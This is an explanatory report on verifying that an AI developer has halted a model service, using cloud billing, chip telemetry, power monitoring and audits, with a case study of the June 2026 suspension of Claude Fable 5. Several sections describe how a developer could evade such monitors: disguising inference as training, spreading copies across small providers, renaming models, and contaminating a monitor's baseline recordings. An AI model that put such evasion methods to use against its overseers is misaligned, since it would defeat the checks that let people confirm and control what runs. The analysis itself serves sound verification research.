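# Cloud providers, chip makers and auditors as verifiers that an AI service has stopped

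## What would have to be confirmed, and who could confirm it

A large AI model is stored as numerical files called weights, and anyone with those files and enough specialised chips can run it. A service halt happens when the company behind a model stops answering requests with it, whether or not it keeps the files. Companies often halt models, usually because a newer one has come out, and nobody asks for proof. Proof matters when others act on the halt, as when a company must suspend a model against its wishes (Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026), or when a rival has agreed to hold back on the same terms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust that others are doing the same, and competing firms have much the same worry.

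A company that claims to have stopped its AI service, the subject firm, has an interest in being believed. An outside party, the verifier, therefore has to check the claim and sign an attestation, a statement of what it found and on what evidence. Three kinds of private business could plausibly sign one: cloud operators that rent out computing, makers of AI chips, and independent auditors.

### Where one model runs

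Claude Opus 5, which the American developer Anthropic released on 24 July 2026, is one example. Anthropic runs its own app, claude.ai, and a programming interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Models overview* listed three more outlets for the models then current: Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. These are managed model platforms, on which a cloud company offers a developer's model to its own customers.

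One cloud can offer a model by more than one route. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offers Opus 5 both through Bedrock, which keeps customers' data inside AWS infrastructure, and through "Claude Platform on AWS", which connects them to Anthropic's own platform. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *Claude Opus 5*, specifies that version 2 runs on infrastructure belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which suggests that not everything in the catalogue does.

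The same model can have several names and addresses. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has different identifiers on Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Vertex AI, though Anthropic guarantees that versions with the same date stamp are identical everywhere. Bedrock and Vertex AI both offer endpoints (web addresses for requests) tied to a region, as well as global endpoints that route each request to wherever there is capacity. A verifier who tests one name at one address therefore learns only about that name at that address.

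Outside the catalogues, a developer can rent bare machines from a cloud provider and run its own software on them, so the provider never handles the model. The developer can also build its own data centres. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list other versions that a developer may be running at any moment: internal research models, preview builds for partners, versions tuned for a single customer, and custom weights transferred to a data centre that the customer controls. They call the mistake of checking only the most visible versions "portfolio blindness".

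### Four claims inside one sentence

"We no longer serve this model" can mean at least four things, some of which an outsider can check much more fully than others.

**Public access has closed.** The app and the API no longer serve the model to anyone. Anybody with an account can test this by sending a request, but the test doesn't show whether customers with special access have lost it. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview by invitation only, and Microsoft's *Claude models* lists it as a gated research preview. To claim a halt honestly, a company must therefore say whether invited customers have also lost access.

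**Every cloud platform that offered the model has stopped serving it.** This requires action by the clouds as well as the developer, and the clouds have made their own commitments to customers. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists an end-of-life date for the model on Bedrock no earlier than 24 July 2027, with a legacy period of at least six months. An abrupt halt would conflict with that schedule, so a cloud provider is unlikely to be a neutral witness.

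**Internal use has stopped.** The company's own staff and automated systems no longer run the model. Customers would not notice whether this had happened, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor might not know about internal deployment by default.

**The company has deleted the weights.** A verifier would have to confirm the deletion of every copy, including backups and any files held by customers. A stored copy needs no running chips, so there is very little to observe.

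The cases that follow mainly concern public access and resale. A firm can end both and still use the model in-house, keeping the files it needs to restart the service. A service halt is therefore a weaker commitment than deletion, and a claim that a service has stopped has to specify the period it covers. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. An attestation that a model was offline on one day does not show that it was offline the next, so verifiers have to keep checking.

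### What each verifier already holds

Cloud operators start with the most information. On a managed platform, the operator receives customers' requests and bills for them. Anthropic prices its models by the volume of text going in and coming out, and an operator that charges in a similar way has a running count for each model, which should drop to zero at a halt. The operator can have this count even if it keeps no record of what customers wrote. AWS, for example, turns on "zero data retention" by default for Opus 5 on Bedrock. An operator that rents out bare machines knows less. It has the contract, the bills and the hours of use, and a 2024 proposal to make cloud providers verifiers centers on whether they could also work out from technical measurements what the machines were doing. In either case, an operator knows only about its own cloud.

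Chip makers know what they sold, to whom, and who has since asked them for support. These records could help show whether the firm being verified has chips it hasn't disclosed, but not whether a chip is running a given model, or running at all. Chips could in principle log their own activity, but Baker and colleagues say this option faces unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges.

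An auditor has only the access its contract provides. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that give assessors non-public information today usually do so under bespoke agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its results. Unlike a cloud provider or chip maker, an auditor can ask about all the places the service might run at once, including the company's own data centres, and can interview staff.

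### Why a negative is harder to attest than a positive

Financial auditors have long treated these as separate problems. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, distinguishes "existence or occurrence" from "completeness". To test existence, an auditor picks an entry in the books and looks for the warehouse or loan it describes. Completeness concerns whether anything that belongs in the books is missing, so the auditor has to start with something outside them, such as a supplier's invoices, and check that it was recorded.

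A claim that an AI service has stopped is a claim that the complete list of its running instances is empty, so a verifier has no instances to sample. Confirming that five known endpoints refuse requests does not rule out a sixth. To do that, the verifier needs a source that would have recorded a sixth endpoint if one existed, preferably a source that the firm being verified did not write.

Current AI audit practice can provide part of this confirmation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to obtain a complete inventory of the models a company developed or modified during the audit period, and to check it against training logs, code repositories and the systems that push models into service. This is a sensible way to catch a forgotten model, but all of those records ordinarily belong to the company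 under audit, so a company determined to hide a service could leave it out of the logs as easily as out of the inventory.

Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience with the harder problem of detecting undeclared activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. It says the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s showed how much assurance about undeclared material mattered. It responded with a multi-year programme to detect hidden activities as well as check declarations, but it still cannot give both kinds of assurance for every state. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for 2024 the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61, which had accepted the same additional inspection rights,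 it could vouch only for the declared material while its evaluation continued. A 2026 European Union statement, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, gives 75 and 63. IAEA inspectors have treaty rights of access and look for a physical substance, advantages that a private verifier of an AI halt lacks.

Baker and colleagues apply the same division to AI. They separate verifying the declared uses of computing from showing that there are no undeclared ones. The second task requires both accounting for everything that happens in known data centres and establishing that there are no hidden ones. Their scheme covers only very large operations, which use thousands of chips over several months. A company quietly using a halted model to answer a few favoured customers might well stay below that threshold.

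The four claims are not equally hard to confirm. A public service has to be findable, which limits how well anyone could hide it. Resale is manageable too, because each cloud can account fully for its own platform, and attestations from a handful of clouds would be enough if the list of clouds were right. The subject firm supplies that list, but a chip maker's sales records or an auditor's reading of the firm's contracts could show whether it is too short. Internal use is harder to confirm because the public doesn't see it and, in the developer's own data centres, no second company keeps a record.

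### How sure a report claims to be

Each auditor's report carries an assurance level, which indicates how much confidence the work supports. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide, sets the general rules for subjects other than company accounts. The main text is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that ISAE 3000 remains in use for work other than financial audits and sustainability reports.

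Under that standard, reasonable assurance is the stronger grade. The auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion in positive form, such as "In our opinion, the company's statement that it stopped serving the model on 1 August is correct in all material respects." Limited assurance involves less work, leaves more risk and uses weaker wording, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong." In both grades a misstatement can be an omission, so a halt statement that left out one cloud platform could be materially wrong even if every word in it were true. If an auditor cannot get enough evidence for either grade and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the auditor has to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

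Practitioners also offer a service below both grades, which carries no assurance. Under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the client and the practitioner agree on a set of steps, the practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results, and readers draw their own conclusions. A report on a halt might record that 500 requests to each of five named endpoints all returned errors on a certain day. Such a report is cheap and quick to produce, and a sceptical rival could repeat some of the steps. The client must acknowledge that the steps suit the purpose, but the practitioner gives no view on whether there were other endpoints, so readers must judge that themselves.

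For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The first takes a few weeks to a few months, relies mostly on what the company tells the auditor, and by their loose estimate costs $300,000 to $600,000. The second takes months, draws on internal documents and staff interviews, and would cost $1 million or more. They say neither level can detect undisclosed systems. The third adds years of continuous access and should catch most concealment, including large secret training runs. They claim to detect relatively small hidden *inference* jobs only at the fourth level, which adds unannounced inspections and monitoring built into the hardware. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests, so hidden inference would mean the service had not stopped. In January 2026 they judged the fourth level infeasible, and guessed it could be feasible by late 2027 if heavy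 investment began soon.

Taken literally, that would put a trustworthy attestation that a service has stopped out of reach for now. But the levels were designed for judging a whole company's risks, and a claim that covers only public access and resale is much narrower. A cloud's billing records might support reasonable assurance about that cloud today. Believing a company suspected of lying when it says the model is running nowhere would take something closer to the fourth level.

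### Firms that ask and firms that resist

Everything so far depends on whether the firm being checked wants the check. A firm that asks for its halt to be confirmed can authorise its cloud providers to release usage records they would otherwise keep confidential, and it can give an auditor its contracts, credentials and time with its engineers. But it cannot waive the confidentiality of its customers, whose prompts and files may sit in the same systems. It also still chooses what to show the verifier, so its consent provides access but does not ensure that the evidence is complete.

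A verifier cannot assume any of this from a firm checked against its will. The rules for agreed-upon procedures let an auditor accept the job only if it expects to obtain the necessary information, and in an assurance engagement without evidence the auditor ends up declining to give a conclusion. A cloud operator may hold relevant records but have no right to disclose them, or to look at more than it already sees in the course of business. The same firm can be eager to satisfy a regulator and unwilling to show its records to competitors who also want to know.

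One response is to treat a refusal of access as evidence. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors follow established auditing standards and draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. Both approaches assume a duty to cooperate, which a company takes on by hiring an auditor and a state by signing a treaty. A company that has only announced a halt doesn't owe its rivals access, and its refusal is weak evidence because it may have trade secrets to protect even if it has stopped.

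## The 2024 proposal to make cloud providers verifiers

Governments already make some private businesses check on their customers. Under international rules against money laundering, banks have to identify the people they deal with, keep records and act to stop illicit payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving a similar job to the companies that rent out AI computing. Such a law would help with developers that refuse access, because the cloud provider would have to check even without the developer's consent.

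Heim and colleagues mostly had very large training runs in mind, and they expected cloud providers to report whatever they found to a regulator. A verifier checking a halt instead looks for inference that should have ended, possibly a small amount of it, and competitors may want the result as much as any government does.

### Four jobs for a cloud provider

The proposal gives cloud providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models and data from theft with guards, cameras and firewalls. Heim and colleagues considered the usual precautions adequate against opportunistic thieves but not against state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, the provider keeps high-level information about who rented which machines and how much they used. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the work on the machines matches what the customer declared. As an enforcer,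 it restricts or cuts off computing for customers that break the rules.

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would in many cases keep its records private until a law or warrant required it to give them to the government, although a regulator might demand automatic reports on large training runs. The proposal makes no provision for informing a rival.

The 2024 proposal rates record keeping as highly feasible, since providers already do most of it. For enforcement, a provider can already close a customer's whole account, but it cannot shut off one particular model on rented machines without looking at the customer's code or data, because it doesn't know which machines are running that model. A provider could therefore confirm fairly confidently that an account is closed, but a developer that halts one model will usually want to keep its account for everything else.

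Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models, such as Amazon Bedrock, from their definition of a compute provider. Their proposal therefore mainly covers rented machines, where a halt is harder to verify because the cloud provider has to infer what is happening from indirect signs.

### What a provider can measure without opening customer files

Heim and colleagues drew on interviews with providers and on published privacy policies to sort the available information into five groups. The table adds what each group could contribute to confirming a halt.

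| Information | Examples | Use in confirming a halt | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, billing addresses, IP addresses | Finding the accounts that belong to the subject firm | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Number and type of machines, hours of use | Setting a ceiling on how much computing the firm had | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Judging whether the work resembles training or inference | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
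| Machine measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | The same judgement in finer detail | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, data and settings | The software and the model itself | Identifying the model | Unclear, and providers normally have no access |

Providers routinely collect customer details, billing records and cluster measurements, and some also collect machine measurements. On bare-metal machines, where the customer controls all the software, the provider has trouble measuring how busy the chips are, but it still controls the network.

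Cloud contracts generally let a provider look at a customer's code and data only with permission, to maintain the service, or when the law requires it. Microsoft worked under similar limits when it investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure. The 2024 proposal therefore concentrates on what a provider can infer from the other four groups about how much computing a customer used and what kind of work it was.

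### Counting the computing

Compute accounting means adding up how much computing a customer has used. For a rough estimate, the provider needs only billing data. It multiplies the number of rented chips by their top speed, the hours of use and the share of top speed they are assumed to have reached. Heim and colleagues estimate that about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 34% of top speed, would need 90 days to perform 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, set that number as the threshold for developers to report a training run.

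A finer method replaces the assumption with measurements. Chips have counters that log executed instructions, and a provider can also use memory traffic, traffic between machines or power draw. Both methods give an upper limit, because some of the counted operations may have been unrelated to the job in question.

That ceiling can confirm a halt only when it is zero. If a developer rents no chips from a cloud, it isn't serving a model there under its own name. A total above zero shows very little about whether the service has stopped. For example, a developer might reserve 20,000 chips for a year, use them to answer requests, and then move them all to training its next model on the day of the halt. Its bill would stay the same because the reservation hasn't changed. Measured use might even rise, because training keeps chips steadily busy while customers' requests come and go.

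Developers are usually short of computing power, so one that stops a service may use the freed capacity for other work, and an unchanged bill is not evidence of cheating. A falling bill is weak evidence that the service has stopped, since the developer may have moved it to another supplier.

### Telling training from inference

The provider therefore needs workload classification, which means judging from measurements what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work together, stay about equally busy for long periods, exchange data in regular patterns, and send little data outside the network. Inference activity rises and falls with demand, and requests and answers have to enter and leave the network.

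The crudest way to classify a job is to look only at what the customer rented, since someone who asks for tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them is probably planning to train a model. Heim and colleagues also sketch a fuller process, in which the provider collects labelled examples of jobs on each kind of large cluster it rents out and uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier. The provider also asks customers to declare their work, checks the declarations automatically and investigates doubtful cases.

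During a halt, the developer might declare that one cluster is now used only for training and that another still serves two permitted models. The provider could test the claim about the training cluster fairly well. On the serving cluster, it could confirm that inference was happening, but this would not show that only the permitted models were running.

There was little evidence for this in 2024. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but warned that researchers in this field had mostly tested on jobs they generated themselves, on a small range of hardware. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

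Later results are better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Collecting them doesn't slow the work or expose the customer's data. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier in response. In the last round, the disguiser could study the classifier's inner workings, and the improved classifier's detection rate for disguises new to it ranged from 43% to 87%. The detection rate was at least 99.6% in every test on several chips at once, but the largest machines had eight chips.

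Another weakness of on-chip readings is that whoever controls the machine can forge them or replay old ones. A cloud provider checking a tenant may be able to secure its own readings, but a rival who distrusts the provider, or a verifier visiting the developer's own data centre, cannot assume the readings are secure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one remedy, in which the hardware signs its measurements with a secret key so that an outsider can check where they came from.

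In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power use from outside the chip. They clamped a current probe to the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Because the probe belongs to the auditor, its readings are much harder to forge than the chip's own, but someone has to enter the building to attach it.

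These studies all tried to detect training disguised as something else, so their results may not carry over to a company cheating on a halt, which would want to disguise inference as training. Rahman and Tajdari explain that training is hard to hide because it requires a backward pass, the step that works out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. Inference has no comparable step that distinguishes it from training, because training also runs the model forwards. Hiding a little inference in a large training job may well be easier than the reverse.

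Some legitimate training also involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the developer adjusts the weights according to how good they were. The halted model might even be the one producing the answers, which would count as internal use and be consistent with an honest halt of the public service.

A clearer sign of training would be changes to the weights in a chip's memory, because training keeps rewriting them and inference doesn't. Heim and colleagues said providers couldn't yet monitor this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such monitoring is less than three years away. It also rejects the popular shortcut of identifying training by its use of more precise numbers than inference, because developers have trained large models at low precision.

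### Telling one model from another

Even a perfect classifier would show only that a cluster was doing inference. The developer could say the cluster was serving a different model, and often that would be true.

Heim and colleagues classed identifying the deployed model as "detailed workload verification", along with checking which data went into training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. They said providers mostly couldn't do these checks without looking at confidential code or data. This is the proposal's most serious gap for verifying halts, because most halts involve one model among several.

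Newer work has narrowed the gap slightly. Rahman and Tajdari report that another 2026 method, WAVE, distinguishes families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy by reading detailed counters on the chip. But it adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a job that took a minute would take at least 13. No provider could impose that on a working service for long. A family is also broader than a model. Two models with the same design but different weights would do nearly the same arithmetic, so there is little reason to expect their measurements to differ much.

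The developer could instead prove which model it is running. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, which can issue a signed statement about the code and data inside without revealing them. In principle, a developer could use this to show that a machine had loaded a permitted model. Heim and colleagues regarded such methods as promising but not yet fully tested in commercial use. Each proof would cover only one machine, though, so to satisfy a sceptic, a developer would need to supply one for every machine that could run the halted model.

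*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the electric current while a chip does the permitted jobs, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. In a day of testing, this caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. To verify a halt, the permitted list would include training and the models still on sale, and the alarm should sound for anything else.

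The weak point is the recording of permitted work. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. That minute and a half of forbidden work in about half an hour of recordings made the monitor miss one of the disguised training runs completely. Checking the monitor with openly declared training would not have exposed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of that. A developer could have a similar effect by keeping the supposedly halted model running while the verifier made its recordings. The experiment also used only one chip and one very small model, so it does not show whether current alone could distinguish two large commercial models.

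### How a customer could get round the checks

Heim and colleagues expected customers to try to hide their work from cloud providers. A customer can alter the pattern of its work, usually by running it less efficiently, and can split a job among several data centres or providers so that none sees all of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that a cloud's apparently separate customers could all be working for one actor.

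Heim and colleagues thought it would be difficult to avoid reporting by splitting a training run among providers. Each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much computing as the last, so if the reporting threshold were just above today's largest models, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers. Few companies could find that many with enough capacity.

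That protection doesn't extend to inference. Training a large model requires many closely connected chips, but each running copy of a finished model can answer requests by itself. A company could put a few copies with each of a dozen small suppliers, under different names, and lose little. To catch this, providers would have to pool information about their customers. Heim and colleagues suggest a privacy-preserving way to do this and note that it could raise antitrust problems.

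Cloud providers may not be impartial. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon as examples of close financial links between developers and their computing suppliers. They thought such partners had unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and that the problem was at least as bad where a developer owned its data centres. Their suggested remedies include whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. Until such safeguards exist, a rival has good reason to treat a provider's statement about its own partner as coming from an interested party.

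### An invented firm with a million chips

An invented example shows how much honest cloud providers could verify. A developer uses 1,000,000 chips. It rents 500,000 from cloud A and 300,000 from cloud B, has 150,000 in its own data centers, and gets the remaining 50,000 through a reseller, a company that rents computing power and rents it out again. The developer announces that it has stopped serving a model. Clouds A and B examine everything the developer rents from them, find no sign of the model, and sign attestations saying so.

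Even if both attestations are true, together they cover 800,000 chips and leave 200,000, or one in five, unexamined. If the halted model had needed 120,000 chips, the developer could have moved the entire service into its own data halls with 30,000 chips to spare, and both attestations would still be true.

A reader with only the two attestations wouldn't know how large the gap was, because the figure of 1,000,000 has to come from another source, such as the developer or a chip maker's sales records.

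The reseller may rent from cloud A, in which case those 50,000 chips sit in A's buildings under the reseller's name. An attestation about the developer's account would not cover them. To include them, cloud A would have to know who was using the reseller's account, and the reseller may be the only company that does.

Even if the reseller also gave an honest attestation, 150,000 chips would remain in the developer's own data centres. One 2026 proposal would have auditors examine the developer's own computing logs. Another possibility is to measure power use from outside. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern that inference lacks. Their method detected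 at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time.

Such a meter might support a claim that the halls had switched mainly to training, but it wouldn't rule out a small service running alongside. In the simulation, one main job accounted for nine-tenths of the AI work's peak power. In this example, the remaining tenth would be 15,000 chips, enough to serve a select group of customers. Kimpson and colleagues point out that other kinds of work with a similar rhythm of power use can look like training, and they have yet to test the method on a real data centre.

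Some doubt remains even about the 800,000 examined chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of training samples as training. If cloud A achieved the same rate on 500,000 chips that were all training, about 5,500 would be misclassified at any moment. Repeated measurements should clear most of them if the errors are random. But if the classifier always misclassifies certain training jobs, repeated measurements would not clear those chips, and a few thousand chips serving the halted model could go unnoticed among them.

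### What became of the American customer-identification rule

Heim and colleagues wrote while the United States was drafting rules that would have given cloud providers part of this job. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Their foreign resellers would have had to do the same, which would have helped with resellers like the one in the example. The proposal also covered reports on large AI training runs, and Heim and colleagues explain that these also concerned foreign customers.

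The proposal rested on two presidential orders (Justia, 2024). The identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, an earlier order on malicious cyber activity, and the reports on AI training came from Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed that basis for the training reports but did not affect the order behind the identity checks. The proposed rule is not binding until the department issues a final version.

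Later measures dealt with cloud providers through chip exports. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export control on advanced chips, and would not enforce it in the meantime. In new guidance, BIS asked chip sellers to look harder at cloud companies when there were warning signs, according to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. BIS also said in a companion statement that supplying American chips or cloud services to AI companies headquartered in China could require a licence if the exporter knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Kharon, a compliance firm.

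BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. The law firm Pillsbury took this to mean that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

The closest thing to the 2024 proposal is a BIS rule from January 2026, which made it easier to get permission to export chips comparable to Nvidia's H200. To benefit, exporters must identify their customers' remote users in listed countries, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie describes export-licence conditions that require the company receiving the chips to screen remote users. If that company rents out computing, the applicant must also verify that the company will not pass weights trained on the chips to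 users whom the licence doesn't name.

These conditions could create a useful record of who has been using certain exported chips abroad. They provide no such record for an American developer using American data centres, and none of them requires a cloud provider to check whether a model is still running or to tell a competitor what it finds.

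## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and no cloud provider had a duty to confirm that they were off. Outsiders had to infer the halt from Anthropic's announcements, a few notices from companies that resold the models, and their own failed requests.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to anyone and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests, such as those for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), went to only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber defence programme.

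### A ban on some users and a halt for everyone

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, in the United States or elsewhere, including its own foreign employees. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all its customers, which caused some alarm abroad.

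Anthropic said it had cut off all customers, which went further than the order required and made the halt easier to check. A single answer from Fable 5 to any customer would have contradicted that claim. If the company had tried to screen users by nationality, a successful request would not by itself have shown a violation, because a verifier would also have had to find out who was behind the account.

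The order took effect immediately, but the service continued for more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's app at 9:01 pm. He also ran a script that sent "hi" to the model through Anthropic's API about once a minute. The request at 9:57:55 pm got a reply, and the next one, at 9:58:59, got an error message telling him to use another model. A statement that Fable 5 was offline on 12 June would have been wrong for most of the day, so an attestation needs a time as well as a date.

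### Who switched off each route

Anthropic controlled its own app and API, and anyone with an account could see when they stopped. Willison's log is the most precise public record of the stop, but it covers only one account, one model name and one address.

AWS also had to end access on Amazon Bedrock. Pingoru, a service that tracks outages, kept a copy of the notice AWS posted at 9:26 pm Eastern time (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). AWS wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions. This was the closest any of the three big clouds came to a public confirmation, but AWS announced only a request and gave no time at which access ended. The copy still listed the incident as ongoing over an hour later.

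At launch, AWS (2026) described the other route, Claude Platform on AWS, as "operated by Anthropic". AWS handled its billing and logins, so it could have seen whether charges stopped, but it was much less able to tell whether the model was still running there.

Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2026) had offered Fable 5 in Copilot, a programming assistant. On 12 June it added a note to its launch post saying that it was following Anthropic's announcement and had suspended the model in every version of Copilot. Some users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, also lost the model, according to HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), a consultant's account.

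No public notice of the halt has come to light for Microsoft Foundry or Google Cloud. *Claude Fable 5* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced the model's arrival on Google Cloud, but Google, unlike GitHub, did not add a note about the suspension to its post. The main public evidence that these two platforms stopped comes from the subject firm itself, Anthropic, which promised on 30 June to "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry". They very probably did stop, since any customer who still had access could have said so.

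The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised customers to find out whether any provider was still routing requests to the models "through managed services or secondary platforms". It also told them to check model names, aliases and fallback settings in their own software, and to keep records of when access ended. Those records would be useful to a verifier because Anthropic did not write them. They would still miss a customer who had secretly kept access, since that customer would be unlikely to share its logs.

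### One model under two names

The halt ended in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which GovConWire describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 use the same underlying model, so outside customers were soon using that model again even though Fable 5 was still suspended.

A verifier who tested only Fable 5's public addresses would have noticed no change. An attestation would have to refer to the weights and list every product built on them to catch such a change. A developer acting in bad faith could exploit the same gap by renaming a model it had promised to stop serving.

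The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article whose publisher disclosed that one of its people sits on Amazon's board. So for a short time the halt had ended on Anthropic's platforms but continued on at least some of the clouds.

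### Internal use and the weights

Anthropic announced that it had removed access for customers and users, but not that its own staff had stopped running the model. The order did not require American employees to stop, but it did cover foreign ones. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that many foreign-born workers at the company needed its models for their jobs. Only Anthropic could have known whether they all lost access. To check, a verifier would have needed the company's staff records and internal access logs, and perhaps interviews with employees.

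Some use of Fable 5 almost certainly continued during the suspension. In that time Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that had worried the government, and Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. Measuring that probably meant running Fable 5 many times. Amazon's testers may also have had access. The day before Fable 5 returned to Bedrock, AWS published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, in which its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, had worked with Anthropic to improve the model's protections.

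Fable 5 was therefore probably running somewhere throughout the halt, so a verifier who detected it would have needed to know who was using it to judge whether the halt had been violated.

Anthropic evidently kept the weights, because the same model came back within three weeks. Nobody had asked the company to delete them. Before the model returned, an outsider couldn't have told from the public evidence whether the weights still existed.

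### The missing attestation

No cloud operator, auditor, government agency or other third party appears to have issued a signed statement confirming that the models were off, on which routes and for how long. The published accounts also do not describe the Commerce Department checking that Anthropic had complied.

People believed the halt for other reasons. Anthropic had publicly objected to the order, was losing business because of it and faced penalties if it disobeyed. It also had a very large number of users, many of whom complained. This was good evidence that the public service had stopped, but much weaker evidence against a small group still having access, which a rival that had also agreed to stop would worry about.

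Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The tests examined what the model refuses to do while it is running, so they helped to settle whether the service could safely restart but not whether it had stopped. They do suggest that a government body can examine a developer's system within a couple of weeks if the developer wants the result badly enough.

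Anthropic could probably have had an auditor confirm the halt in the same period. It kept Fable 5 prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for misuse, so an auditor on 1 July could have searched the records for the entire suspension. The auditor would have needed a way to do this without reading customers' confidential material. By August, Anthropic would have deleted the records.

### What a managed platform could have signed

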